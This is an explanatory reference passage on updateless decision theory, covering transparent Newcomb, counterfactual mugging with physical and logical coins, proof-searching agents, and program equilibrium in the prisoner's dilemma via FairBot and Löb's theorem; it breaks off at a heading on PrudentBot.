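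Searching over policies isn't enough by itself. If an agent wrote `box_b = 1000000` into the code and then searched over policies, it would find that every policy that two-boxes on a full box yields $1,001,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" mainly because choosing a policy after conditioning on the observation doesn't have the desired effect.

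### Where updatelessness came from

Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* argued for one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. A 2009 review of the book lists his case for one-boxing among the more important steps in an attempt to derive "ought" from "is". In 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a harder problem in which an agent loses a coin toss and must decide whether to pay someone who, if the agent had won, would have rewarded it for being willing to pay.

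Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, proposed a general method in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. Dai's agent receives an input that represents all its memories and sensory data. It considers what would happen in all the programs that might describe its world if it returned one output for this input instead of another. Even if the input seems to rule out a program, the agent doesn't set that program's probability to 0. It can ignore a program that never calls it with that input, unless the program depends on its output in some other way.

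Transparent Newcomb shows why that condition matters. The agent's answer when it sees a full box affects what happens even in a world where box B is empty, because the predictor in that world also ran A(full).

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, it draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and must predict the color of each. The best rule is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the probability Bayesian updating gives. More generally, Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but the reverse isn't always possible. They trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and to work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in 2004.

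Dai's first version chose an output only for the input it had received. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls it UDT 1.0 and explains its flaw with an example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If UDT 1.0 expects that it would have taken $10 after the other result, it may take $10 too. In February 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy and always gets the $20.

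McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the later version as a formula. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum runs over possible courses of events E. M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is how much it values E. Here U is a function, not the world program. The agent finds the best mapping, f*, without using its input X, and returns f*(X) when it receives X. The proof-based search over policies has the same structure, with proofs in place of the probabilities.

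### Leaving $1,000 on the table

The most serious objection is that the agent can see $1,001,000 and nothing it does now will remove any of the money, yet it leaves with only $1,000,000. The same objection applies to the traveler once in town, since the driver can't take back the rescue and paying only costs the traveler $1,000.

This objection is stronger than the causal theorist's argument about the opaque box. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box because doing so is good news about its contents, but when the box is transparent, the choice brings no further news. Yudkowsky and Soares find that causal and evidential agents both two-box, provided that the evidential agent didn't start out certain that it would one-box. Both therefore see an empty box. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the evidential traveler likewise reasons that paying brings no further good news once the city is in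 sight.

The objector can accept that it pays to be the kind of agent that one-boxes. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing beforehand should do so. But in Schwarz's view, such a commitment effectively turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of deciding based on its own information and goals. The benefits of a commitment are no reason for someone who hasn't made one to leave $1,000 behind.

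One reply is that the situation in the objection can't arise. In U, no agent two-boxes in front of a full box, because the predictor would have left the box empty. Chris Leong, in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, accepts that one-boxing is the only choice consistent with a perfect predictor and a full box. For the agent to have a decision, we must relax some assumption, and Leong relaxes the assumption that the agent is really there, since it may only be a simulation run by the predictor. A commenter responded with a short program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Leong didn't dispute the program, but argued that it still has to be justified as a reading of the problem, and that whether it is a good reading is a matter of convention, not mathematics.

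That reply works only if the predictor is perfect. If she is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred agents that would two-box on seeing a full box will find the box full and leave with $1,001,000. One can still defend the updateless policy as better on average, but the objector has already granted that.

A different reply appeals to the agent's uncertainty about where it is. A(full) runs once in the prediction and, if the box is full, once at the boxes, and the input is the same in both runs. Soares and Fallenstein say of a similar case that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really making the observation or is only part of someone's prediction. Even a causal theorist could one-box for this reason. If the agent is in the prediction, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth at least $999,000 to the agent at the boxes. If it is at the boxes, one-boxing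 costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if the chance of being in the prediction is above 0.1%, as long as the simulated agent cares about what the real one gets.

But this argument changes the problem, because the agent no longer knows that it is looking at a full box. Leong also doubts that the predictor's simulation has to be the agent in any relevant sense. The simulation only has to reproduce the agent's decisions, not the rest of its mind. A predictor who proved theorems about A(full) would give the agent even less reason to think it was inside a prediction.

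*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* considers having an evidential agent commit early, and points out that the agent must fully understand the problem and have a chance to commit before it learns what is in the boxes. An agent that first hears of the problem while looking at the boxes can't do this. An updateless agent doesn't need to commit in advance, because it works out what it would have committed to and does that.

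Schwarz's automaton is also an awkward description of this agent. Every agent in these problems is a program, including the ones that update. This one searches over policies when it receives its observation, so no earlier version of it has committed it to a policy. The objector's remaining complaint is that the agent should look for the best action now rather than the best policy.

Some philosophers think that both sides can be right, because updateless theories are about which policies are best, while causal and evidential theories are about which actions are best. Demski attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and a similar one to William MacAskill. *Coherent Care* argues against this view.

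Demski distinguishes two uses of decision theory. One is to advise an agent that already has certain beliefs and options, such as an agent in front of a full box. The other is to design a decision procedure, put it into a problem, and see how well it does. For the second purpose, a decision problem is a function that takes a procedure, may call it in several situations, and returns a payoff. U is a function of this sort with A already inserted. (The predictor in the previous section isn't allowed, because Demski's problems can't read the procedure's source code.)

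The advantage of the design approach is that we can check whether a procedure could ever face the problem as described. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs the problem gives it match what happens, and argues that it is unfair to judge a procedure on false information. Transparent Newcomb creates a difficulty here because the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even when the box will be empty. On a strict definition, that makes the problem uncalibrated for some procedures. Repairing it would mean telling the agent only that it sees what appears to be a full box and that the agent itself might be imaginary. A looser definition allows such hypothetical questions, so the problem needs no repair. Demski concludes that anyone who accepts the looser definition and judges procedures by their average payoff should say that one-boxing is better.

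A defender of the advice approach can reject either condition. David Lewis, for example, wanted causal decision theory to cover agents with mistaken beliefs about themselves, and it makes sense to advise someone whose beliefs are wrong. Demski's other argument, which doesn't depend on calibration, is that an agent is a collection of decisions that mostly serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. Two-boxing on a full box does set them against each other, because the agent's answer to the predictor's question ensures that it will face an empty one. This argument is persuasive if the agent at the full box and the agent at the empty box want the same thing. The objector can reply that the agent looking at $1,001,000 wants to leave with as much of it as possible and doesn't care what would have happened to an agent in front of an empty box.

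Demski also concedes that updatelessness has a drawback. A causal or evidential agent can decide from its present beliefs and options, while an updateless agent also needs a *prior*, a view of the possibilities from before it made any observations. In these programs the agent is simply given its prior, which is the complete source code of U. A traveler who wakes up in town with no memory of the desert could still work out that refusing to pay saves $1,000, but not why paying might be better.

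## Counterfactual mugging with a physical and a mathematical coin

In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent that follows the best policy ends up richer than the agent that updates, but Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a case where it ends up poorer. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the rules and asks for the money. Nothing else depends on the answer, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

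Before the toss, an agent that pays can expect to gain an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while an agent that refuses can expect $0. Someone who knew of the game in advance could commit to paying by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. In Nesov's version, the agent can't do this because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

### Averaging the two sides

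The oracle agent and modal UDT have no probabilities of their own. They look for proofs about what U returns, and U returns a single number. The odds of the coin therefore have to go into U, which works out what happens on each side and returns the average:

```
def U():
    if_heads = 10000 if A(tails) == pay else 0   # the prediction
    if_tails = -100 if A(tails) == pay else 0    # the request
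    return 0.5 * if_heads + 0.5 * if_tails
```

The agent chooses only if the coin lands tails, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing one action. The rest of the argument follows the one for Newcomb's problem.

1. If A(tails) = pay, then U() = 5,000 − 50 = 4,950. PA can prove this from U's code.
2. If A(tails) = refuse, both sides give 0, so U() = 0. PA can prove this too.
3. If PA is sound, the chicken rule ensures that neither action has any other provable payoff. The oracle agent compares 4,950 with 0 and pays.

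Modal UDT also pays. Suppose its list starts with an outcome that U never returns, and it tries paying first. Its formula is then p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p, the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that p now means "the agent pays".

*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a similar program with heads and tails swapped, in which a separate function makes the prediction and the agent has to work out how accurate that function is. If Omega is right with probability q whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 50.5%. For a proof-searching agent, U would also have to include q.

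Another method is to count equally likely cases. Slepnev uses it for a forgetful driver who must go straight at one intersection and turn off at the next. The driver can't tell the two apart, but sees a coin flip at each. The agent looks for a policy that provably gets the driver home for all four results of the two flips, then for exactly three, and so on. The best policy it can find provably works for one of the four results, for example going straight after heads and turning off after tails. Counterfactual mugging has only two cases, and adding up their payoffs gives 9,900 for paying and 0 for refusing.

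### Keeping only the side that came up

Suppose the agent sees tails and removes the heads side from the program:

```
def U_tails():
    return -100 if A(tails) == pay else 0
```

PA now proves that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, so the agent refuses. Omega can predict this, so the agent would have received nothing on heads either, and its average payoff is $0.

Searching over policies doesn't help, because the best policy for U_tails is to refuse. Whether the agent accepts the mugging depends on what U counts as a payoff. A comment on *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* makes the same point about updateless theories in general, that accepting the mugging looks reasonable under some utility functions but not others.

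In transparent Newcomb, an agent that wrote "box B is full" into its code ensured that the box was empty. U_tails doesn't have this defect, because the coin really did land tails and refusing really does save $100, so we can't dismiss the situation as impossible. Nesov makes the case harder by supposing that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all the worlds of a quantum multiverse. U_tails then describes nearly everything that physically happens, and the 0.5s in U are only the probabilities as they appeared before the toss.

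### Whether to pay after a coin toss

According to the wiki page *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent that follows either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay. Paying has no good effects, and once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is not evidence of anything good either.

A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that Omega instead tells the agent that the coin landed heads, and that it would have received $10,000 if it had been the kind of agent that pays on tails. An agent that refuses to pay would then wish it were the kind that pays. The commenter argued that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who does X in situation Y has to do X when Y comes up. An opponent can agree that the agent would have this wish after heads, but reply that only an agent that sees heads has a reason for it, and this agent has seen tails.

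Another commenter retold the problem with a lottery. Two tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000, and a neighbor, Bob, buys one for $100 for a friend who is out. The ticket loses, and Bob asks the friend for $100. Many people would pay him, but others pointed out that the friend has a continuing relationship with Bob, and that Bob's purchase didn't depend on a prediction that the friend would repay him.

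A symmetric version of the problem tests the case for refusing more directly. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that considers only the side it sees will refuse, because paying costs $100 and doesn't affect the reward on that side. It therefore does worse than the agent that always pays, however the coin lands. This is a strong argument against a general rule of ignoring the other side, although in Nesov's original problem the agent on tails still has nothing to gain by paying.

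Someone writing a program before the toss has a clear reason to make it pay, because U is the right description of the problem and a program that pays earns $4,950 more on average. For an agent already on the tails side, the argument for paying also needs the premise that the agent should still care about what would have happened on heads. The proof search can't supply that premise, so the agent will act on it only if U already includes it.

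### A digit of π instead of a coin

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid if the digit were even. As a program:

```
def U():
    if digit_of_pi(10000) % 2 == 0:
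        return -100 if A(even) == pay else 0
    return 10000 if A(even) == pay else 0
```

Both branches are present, and the agent evaluates its policies in the complete program without using what Omega tells it. It still refuses.

1. Computing a digit of π is a finite calculation, so PA proves that the digit is 8 and therefore even.
2. PA then proves that U returns from its first branch.
3. It follows that if the agent pays, U() = −100, and if it refuses, U() = 0. PA proves both statements.
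4. The chicken rule excludes any other provable payoffs, so the oracle agent refuses.

Modal UDT gives the same result. If its list of outcomes is $10,000, $0 and −$100, and it tries paying first, its formula reduces to p ↔ □¬p, as in the button example, so it pays only if PA is inconsistent.

The programmer could make both agents pay by replacing the test of the digit with the average from the coin version. But the digit would then no longer appear in U, and the programmer, rather than the agents, would have decided to treat it as a coin.

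### What Omega predicts when the digit is odd

The 10,001st digit is 5. If the game uses that digit, Omega must predict what the agent would do if the digit were even. In the program above, Omega runs A with the input `even`, in effect telling the agent something false. PA proves that the digit is odd, so it also proves that paying yields $10,000, and the agent pays. This run is only the prediction, so the agent loses no money and collects the reward.

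Nesov instead imagines that Omega makes its prediction by finding the part of the agent's code that computes the parity, replacing it with the answer "even", and running the altered code. A program that pays only when it calculates that the digit is odd will refuse in this run, so Omega gives it nothing.

The two prediction methods give different average payoffs over many games in which half the digits are even. The table was calculated for this report from the rules above.

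| Program | Omega gives the input "even" | Omega edits the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

A proof-searching agent behaves like the program in the last row. When Omega only supplies an input, the agent benefits from knowing the digit and does better than one that always pays. The usual dispute about the mathematical coin therefore arises only if Omega predicts what the agent would do if the digit *were* even, rather than what it would do if it were *told* that the digit is even.

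Omega's prediction of what the agent would do if the digit of π were different is hard to define. A physical coin enters the agent's code as a single input, which Omega can easily change. Nesov acknowledges that the digit may not appear as a separate piece of code, and argues that the meaning of the problem determines what to alter. This is a serious difficulty for a proof-searching agent, because it derives facts about π from its axioms and has no single input for Omega to change. If Omega added the false axiom "the digit is even" to PA, the resulting theory would be inconsistent and prove every statement. The oracle agent would then take the first action on its list, so its reward would depend on whether paying happened to be listed first.

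One commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even, just as there is none to what it would do if 1 were even. Nesov replied that changing the parity of 1 would require far more extensive surgery, but the idea is the same. The commenter also found a reason for the agent to pay. If Omega predicts by editing code, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or Omega has altered the calculation, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit's parity.

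When the digit is odd, PA proves both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because the premise is false. In the comments on his post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev welcomed a different rule for Omega, under which it accepts whichever statement has the shorter proof. A reader objected that if the digit is very easy to calculate, no agent may be able to make the right proof shorter, and asked why an agent should lose money for that. Slepnev answered that a logical coin perhaps has to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

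### When the search is too short

A proof-searching agent that can't calculate the digit is in a different position from someone waiting for a coin to land. Suppose the digit is so distant that no proof within the agent's length limit settles its parity. The agent can prove that refusing yields $0, since that holds for either parity, but it can't prove whether paying yields −$100 or $10,000.

Slepnev's 2010 agent finds only one payoff, the $0 for refusing, so it refuses. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* prescribes giving up when any action lacks a provable payoff, and an agent that follows this rule gives up here. An agent that looks for lower bounds instead proves that paying yields at least −$100 and refusing yields at least $0, so it also refuses.

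Neither action has a provable payoff if we change U slightly so that Omega also gives every agent $1 when the digit is odd. Refusing then yields $0 or $1, and the 2010 agent does whatever it is programmed to do when its search finds nothing. None of these agents can assign a 50% probability to a statement because they can't find a proof either way.

### Deduction as updating

Slepnev has described PA as "updateful", since proving a sentence amounts to finding out that it holds. With the physical coin, the agent conditions on tails, which discards the heads side and turns U into U_tails. With the mathematical coin, once PA proves that the digit is even, the new U is provably equivalent to a program without the branch for odd digits. In both cases the agent stops caring about the possibility that would have justified paying.

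An updateless agent avoids this with the physical coin because it gives the two universes fixed weights and ignores which one it is in, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) explains. The digit's parity, however, follows from the axioms the agent uses to evaluate its policies, not from an observation it could ignore, so an agent with a provability oracle rules out the odd branch before Omega says anything.

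Wei Dai made a similar point in a 2023 comment on cousin_it's post. Dai wrote that UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, is "not updateless with regard to logical facts". The obvious fix is to make it updateless about those facts too, but Dai considers it an open question how to do this without causing other problems.

### Whether to pay on the digit

In the discussion of Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Nesov defended refusing to pay when the coin is mathematical. On this view, the agent learns from a coin toss where it is among possibilities that all still count, but it can learn from a mathematical fact that one of the possibilities doesn't exist. Nesov also thought of paying as coordination between the agent's counterparts in the two outcomes. They can't use the result of a coin toss, because they see different results. But both can calculate and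 use the digit, and the world where the digit is odd then has no weight.

Slepnev set out the opposing argument in the same discussion and in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, using the example of a program that has to write its own successor. The first program can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the first program receives whatever the successor wins or loses. The first program only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A program that gives each parity a 50% chance accepts the bet and writes a successor that pays. If a good decision theory always does what it would have committed to in advance, the successor should pay even if it wasn't designed to.

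Nesov objected that being asked already implies that the digit is even, so a plan for that situation has to take this into account. Slepnev conceded that this defeated his argument, then withdrew the concession. Nesov also came to doubt his position and wrote that he no longer knew the correct decision in Dai's problem.

In Dai's problem, an agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, because the millionth digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. Dai asks whether the paperclip-maker should also honor deals it would have made if it didn't know the first digit of π, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Dai saw a practical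 version of the problem in two people building an AI together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more about what it can achieve.

The successor argument gives the agent a reason to pay only if someone who didn't know the digit wrote the program, or could have committed it to a policy earlier. It gives no reason to pay when the coin is a fact like 1 + 1 = 2, which anyone able to write the program would know. But this makes the verdict depend on the agent's history. Two identical programs facing the same digit could have different reasons to act, because one programmer had looked up the digit and the other hadn't. Someone who thinks a decision should depend only on the agent's present knowledge and goals will find that hard to accept.

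### The same coin every week

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) challenges the case for paying even when the coin is physical. In its example, Omega returns every week but always uses the original toss. On tails it asks for $100 each week forever, and on heads it would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. If the value of money is linear, paying every week is as good a deal as paying once, so an updateless agent never stops. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many readers will feel foolish for helping a heads world that never existed, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

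His underlying concern is learning. The claim that an updateless agent pays assumes that its prior matches the puzzle, as the 0.5s in U do. A realistic agent would have to learn what problem it faces, starting from a broad prior that includes strange possibilities. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to update in all other situations. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with this prior who is born on Earth refuses to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards.

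A commenter on Nesov's post had earlier invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is r, paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − r) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000r, so refusing is better when r is above about 33%. A proof-searching agent would derive this from a U that contained both predictors, but it has no way to tell whether the value of r is right.

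Demski considers a principle called Eventual Learning as a possible remedy. The agent chooses policies using a prior that is eventually updated on each observation, after a delay. It can therefore pay in a new mugging, but in the weekly game it eventually accepts that the coin landed tails and stops paying. Demski doesn't endorse this principle as a requirement of rationality. An imagined critic in the essay objects that an agent that updates at all has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it doesn't, and that the updateless agent departs from the locally best action only for a good reason. Demski replies that the reason is only as good as the prior. People are still working out which prior they endorse, and they would want an AI acting for them to learn the answer rather than be updateless about it.

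This reply does more to weaken the case for paying forever than the case for paying once. In Nesov's puzzle, everyone agrees that the coin was fair, so the agent has no need to doubt its prior. With a digit of π, the agent does have reason to doubt it, because the 50% chance described someone's ignorance and the agent now knows what that person didn't.

### What a proof-based treatment would need

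To pay Omega for the right reason when the coin is a digit, a proof-searching agent would have to reason about a world where the digit is odd, even though it can prove that the digit is even. It would also have to use its knowledge of the digit in other problems, such as an ordinary bet offered by Omega, where it should calculate the digit and win.

Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt, mostly by Slepnev and Paul Christiano, to meet both demands. The agent replaces PA alone with several weighted theories, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd", each with weight one half. One of these two theories is inconsistent and proves everything, but if the digit is distant, proofs of absurd statements need a long calculation to reach the contradiction, so short proofs can still be informative.

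The agent samples proofs at random from the theories, with longer proofs less likely, and discards invalid ones. To evaluate a program B, it considers the valid proofs of statements of the form "if A runs B, then U() = u". It uses the share of these proofs that lead to a given u as the probability of that payoff. The agent then runs the program with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose Omega predicts by editing the calculation. Short proofs then show that a program that always pays gets −$100 in the "even" theory and $10,000 in the "odd" theory. If the short proofs dominate and the two theories contribute equally, the program is worth about $4,950. A program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd is worth about $0, because it refuses in the "even" theory and Omega predicts a refusal in the "odd" one. In an ordinary bet, a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly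 wins in both theories. The agent chooses among programs because, if it chose directly between betting on even and betting on odd, it would take the bet without calculating anything.

An earlier approach at the workshop was to build theories by adding axioms one at a time, rejecting only those that led to a *short* contradiction. It could not continue when an axiom and its negation both led to short contradictions.

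The final version still needs someone to choose the theories, their weights and the penalty for long proofs. The penalty matters most when the mathematical fact is easy to work out. For the first digit of π, a short calculation is enough to produce a contradiction, so absurd proofs carry much more weight and the estimates become unreliable. U must also describe how Omega makes its prediction, which the method doesn't specify. Slepnev later speculated that updateless reasoning about mathematics might require replacing first-order logic, the logic in which PA is formulated, but had no idea what the replacement would look like.

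## The prisoner's dilemma against copies and similar agents

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Two cooperators get R each, and two defectors get P each. If only one player defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. The examples here use T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, as in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016).

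The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard argument for defecting. Defecting pays T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if the other player defects. It is better in both cases, just as two-boxing is for the causal theorist. But two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

The argument for defecting holds the other player's choice fixed. A proof-based agent has the source code of both players, so it may be able to prove that the two choices are linked.

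### Playing against an exact copy

If the other player runs the same program, the game looks like this, with C for cooperating and D for defecting:

```
def U():
    me, other = A(), A()
    if me == C: return 2 if other == C else 0
    return 3 if other == C else 1
```

Both calls return the same action, so U returns 2 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent. Cooperating corresponds to one-boxing, the copy's cooperation to a full box B, and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 to $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so being updateless makes no difference.

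The same proofs work here. The oracle agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. Modal UDT, with cooperation first and all four payoffs on its list, again has the formula p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p, and PA+2 proves that it cooperates. Nisan's arithmetical agent treats its two actions differently, and Nisan also checked that it still cooperates with itself when the actions swap roles.

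People made this argument informally long before anyone wrote such agents. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote J. V. Howard's account. The argument is that two perfectly rational players in the same situation will reach the same answer, like two good students doing the same sum, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Its weak point is the premise that the players will choose alike, but in U that premise is a theorem.

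The case for cooperation is less clear for people, or for programs that are merely similar, than for exact copies. The usual argument is that twins running the same algorithm must get the same output. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* disputes that this leads realistic twins to cooperate. Modal UDT can be used to check how much similarity is enough for cooperation.

### Two agents with the same rules

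Suppose now that A and B are separate programs, perhaps in different programming languages. Both are modal UDT with the same proof system, list of payoffs, order of actions and default. Let a be "A cooperates" and b be "B cooperates". A runs these tests in order and acts on the first that succeeds:

| A's test | Succeeds if PA proves |
|---|---|
| 1. Cooperating yields 3 | ¬a |
| 2. Defecting yields 3 | a ∨ b |
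| 3. Cooperating yields 2 | a → b |
| 4. Defecting yields 2 | a |
| 5. Cooperating yields 1 | ¬a |
| 6. Defecting yields 1 | b → a |
| 7. Cooperating yields 0 | a → ¬b |
| 8. Defecting yields 0 | a |

The second row, for example, comes from simplifying "if A defects, then A defects and B cooperates". B's tests are the same with a and b exchanged.

PA can prove that the two agents act alike, so the game reduces to play against an exact copy, and both agents cooperate. A's rule has the form a ↔ φ(a, b). B follows the same rule with the roles reversed, so b ↔ φ(b, a). Swapping a and b leaves this pair of equations unchanged, so if (a, b) is a solution, (b, a) is too. Every letter in φ is inside a box, so by the fixed point theorem all solutions are provably equivalent. PA therefore proves a ↔ b.

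### Changing one detail at a time

The symmetry argument fails when the agents' rules differ, but we can still use the chain of worlds to work out what the agents do. In the examples below, both agents list cooperation first unless stated otherwise. The calculations in this section's tables are original to this reference.

The default action does not affect what the agents do. Suppose A's default is to cooperate and B's is to defect. Both agents cooperate at stage 0, defect at stage 1, and cooperate from stage 2 on, as before. At every stage some test succeeds, so neither agent ever uses its default.

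The order of the actions matters much more. Suppose that A lists cooperation first and B lists defection first:

| Stage | A | B | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 3 |
| 1 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| 4 and later | default | default | depends on the defaults |

At stage 0 every test succeeds, so each agent takes the action it lists first. The agents list their actions in different orders, and this difference alone leads them through all four combinations of actions. By stage 4, each action has had two different payoffs, so no test succeeds for either agent and both use their defaults. Two agents that both list defection first would have cooperated, and PA+1 would have proved it. Neither order is bad in itself, but both agents need to use the same one.

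Omitting a payoff from one agent's list has the same effect. If B doesn't test for a payoff of 3, the agents again go through all four combinations by stage 3, though in a different order, and then fall back on their defaults.

In the last variation, the agents differ only in their axioms. A searches for proofs in PA and B searches in PA+1, so B's tests exclude stage 0.

| Stage | A, using PA | B, using PA+1 | Payoffs to A and B |
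|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 3 |
| 4 | default | cooperates | 3 and 0, or 2 and 2 |
| 5 and later, if A's default is to defect | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| 5 and later, if A's default is to cooperate | cooperates | default | 2 and 2, or 0 and 3 |

By stage 4, A has no proofs left, but B has one. B ignores stage 0, the only stage so far at which both agents cooperated, so it can prove that if it cooperates, A defects and B gets 0. B has no proof of an exact payoff for defecting, so it acts on the proof it has and cooperates.

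If A's default is to defect, B's proof remains valid and A exploits B at every later stage. B loses because it has the stronger axioms. If A's default is to cooperate, both agents cooperate at stage 4. That refutes B's proof, so B then uses its own default and exploits A if that default is to defect.

As with the proof-searching predictor, part of the problem is that modal UDT looks for exact payoffs. An agent that searched for lower bounds would never accept a proof that cooperating yields 0, because defecting provably yields at least 1. Two such agents with the same rules still cooperate. But if they order their actions differently, or if one uses PA and the other PA+1, both defect whatever their defaults are, so neither is exploited.

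### Agents built to cooperate

Other researchers set out to find a program that would achieve cooperation. In the 1980s, Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed the program now called CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. It is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would defect against each other.

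FairBot uses a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot is also unexploitable. Its behavior against another FairBot is less obvious, because each one's action depends on a proof about the other's. Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues published the argument. Let a and b be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate, respectively.

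1. From the source code, PA proves □b → a and □a → b.
2. So it proves (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b).
3. A proof of a ∧ b yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
4. Putting these together, PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b. Both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

The result depends on which statement the agents try to prove, not on any preference for good outcomes. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study the reverse of FairBot, an agent that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. By the same reasoning, two such agents prove that they both defect, so both defect. The paper reports that most computer science graduate students guess wrong about FairBot's counterpart with a limited search, usually because they expect the search to fail in an endless regress.

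FairBot also cooperates despite differences that prevent modal UDT from cooperating. A FairBot that uses PA and one that uses PA+1 cooperate, because PA+1 proves everything PA proves. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even when their axioms are incompatible. A FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent cooperates with one that assumes PA is consistent, since both accept every proof in PA. An extra proof can only move a FairBot toward cooperating, but it can move modal UDT in either direction, because modal UDT also searches for proofs that favor defecting.

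Two FairBots are in *program equilibrium*, meaning neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that Löb's theorem shows the FairBots cooperate, and soundness shows that a player who switched to a defecting program would face defection in return. Two programs that always defect are also in program equilibrium, so readable source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

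Critch uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory. If two FairBots in separate rooms print their answers at the same moment, neither answer affects the other, so a causal theorist could say that either FairBot would gain by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so none can get this gain. A causal theorist can object, as in Newcomb's problem, by distinguishing the best program to submit from the best act.

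### What PrudentBot adds

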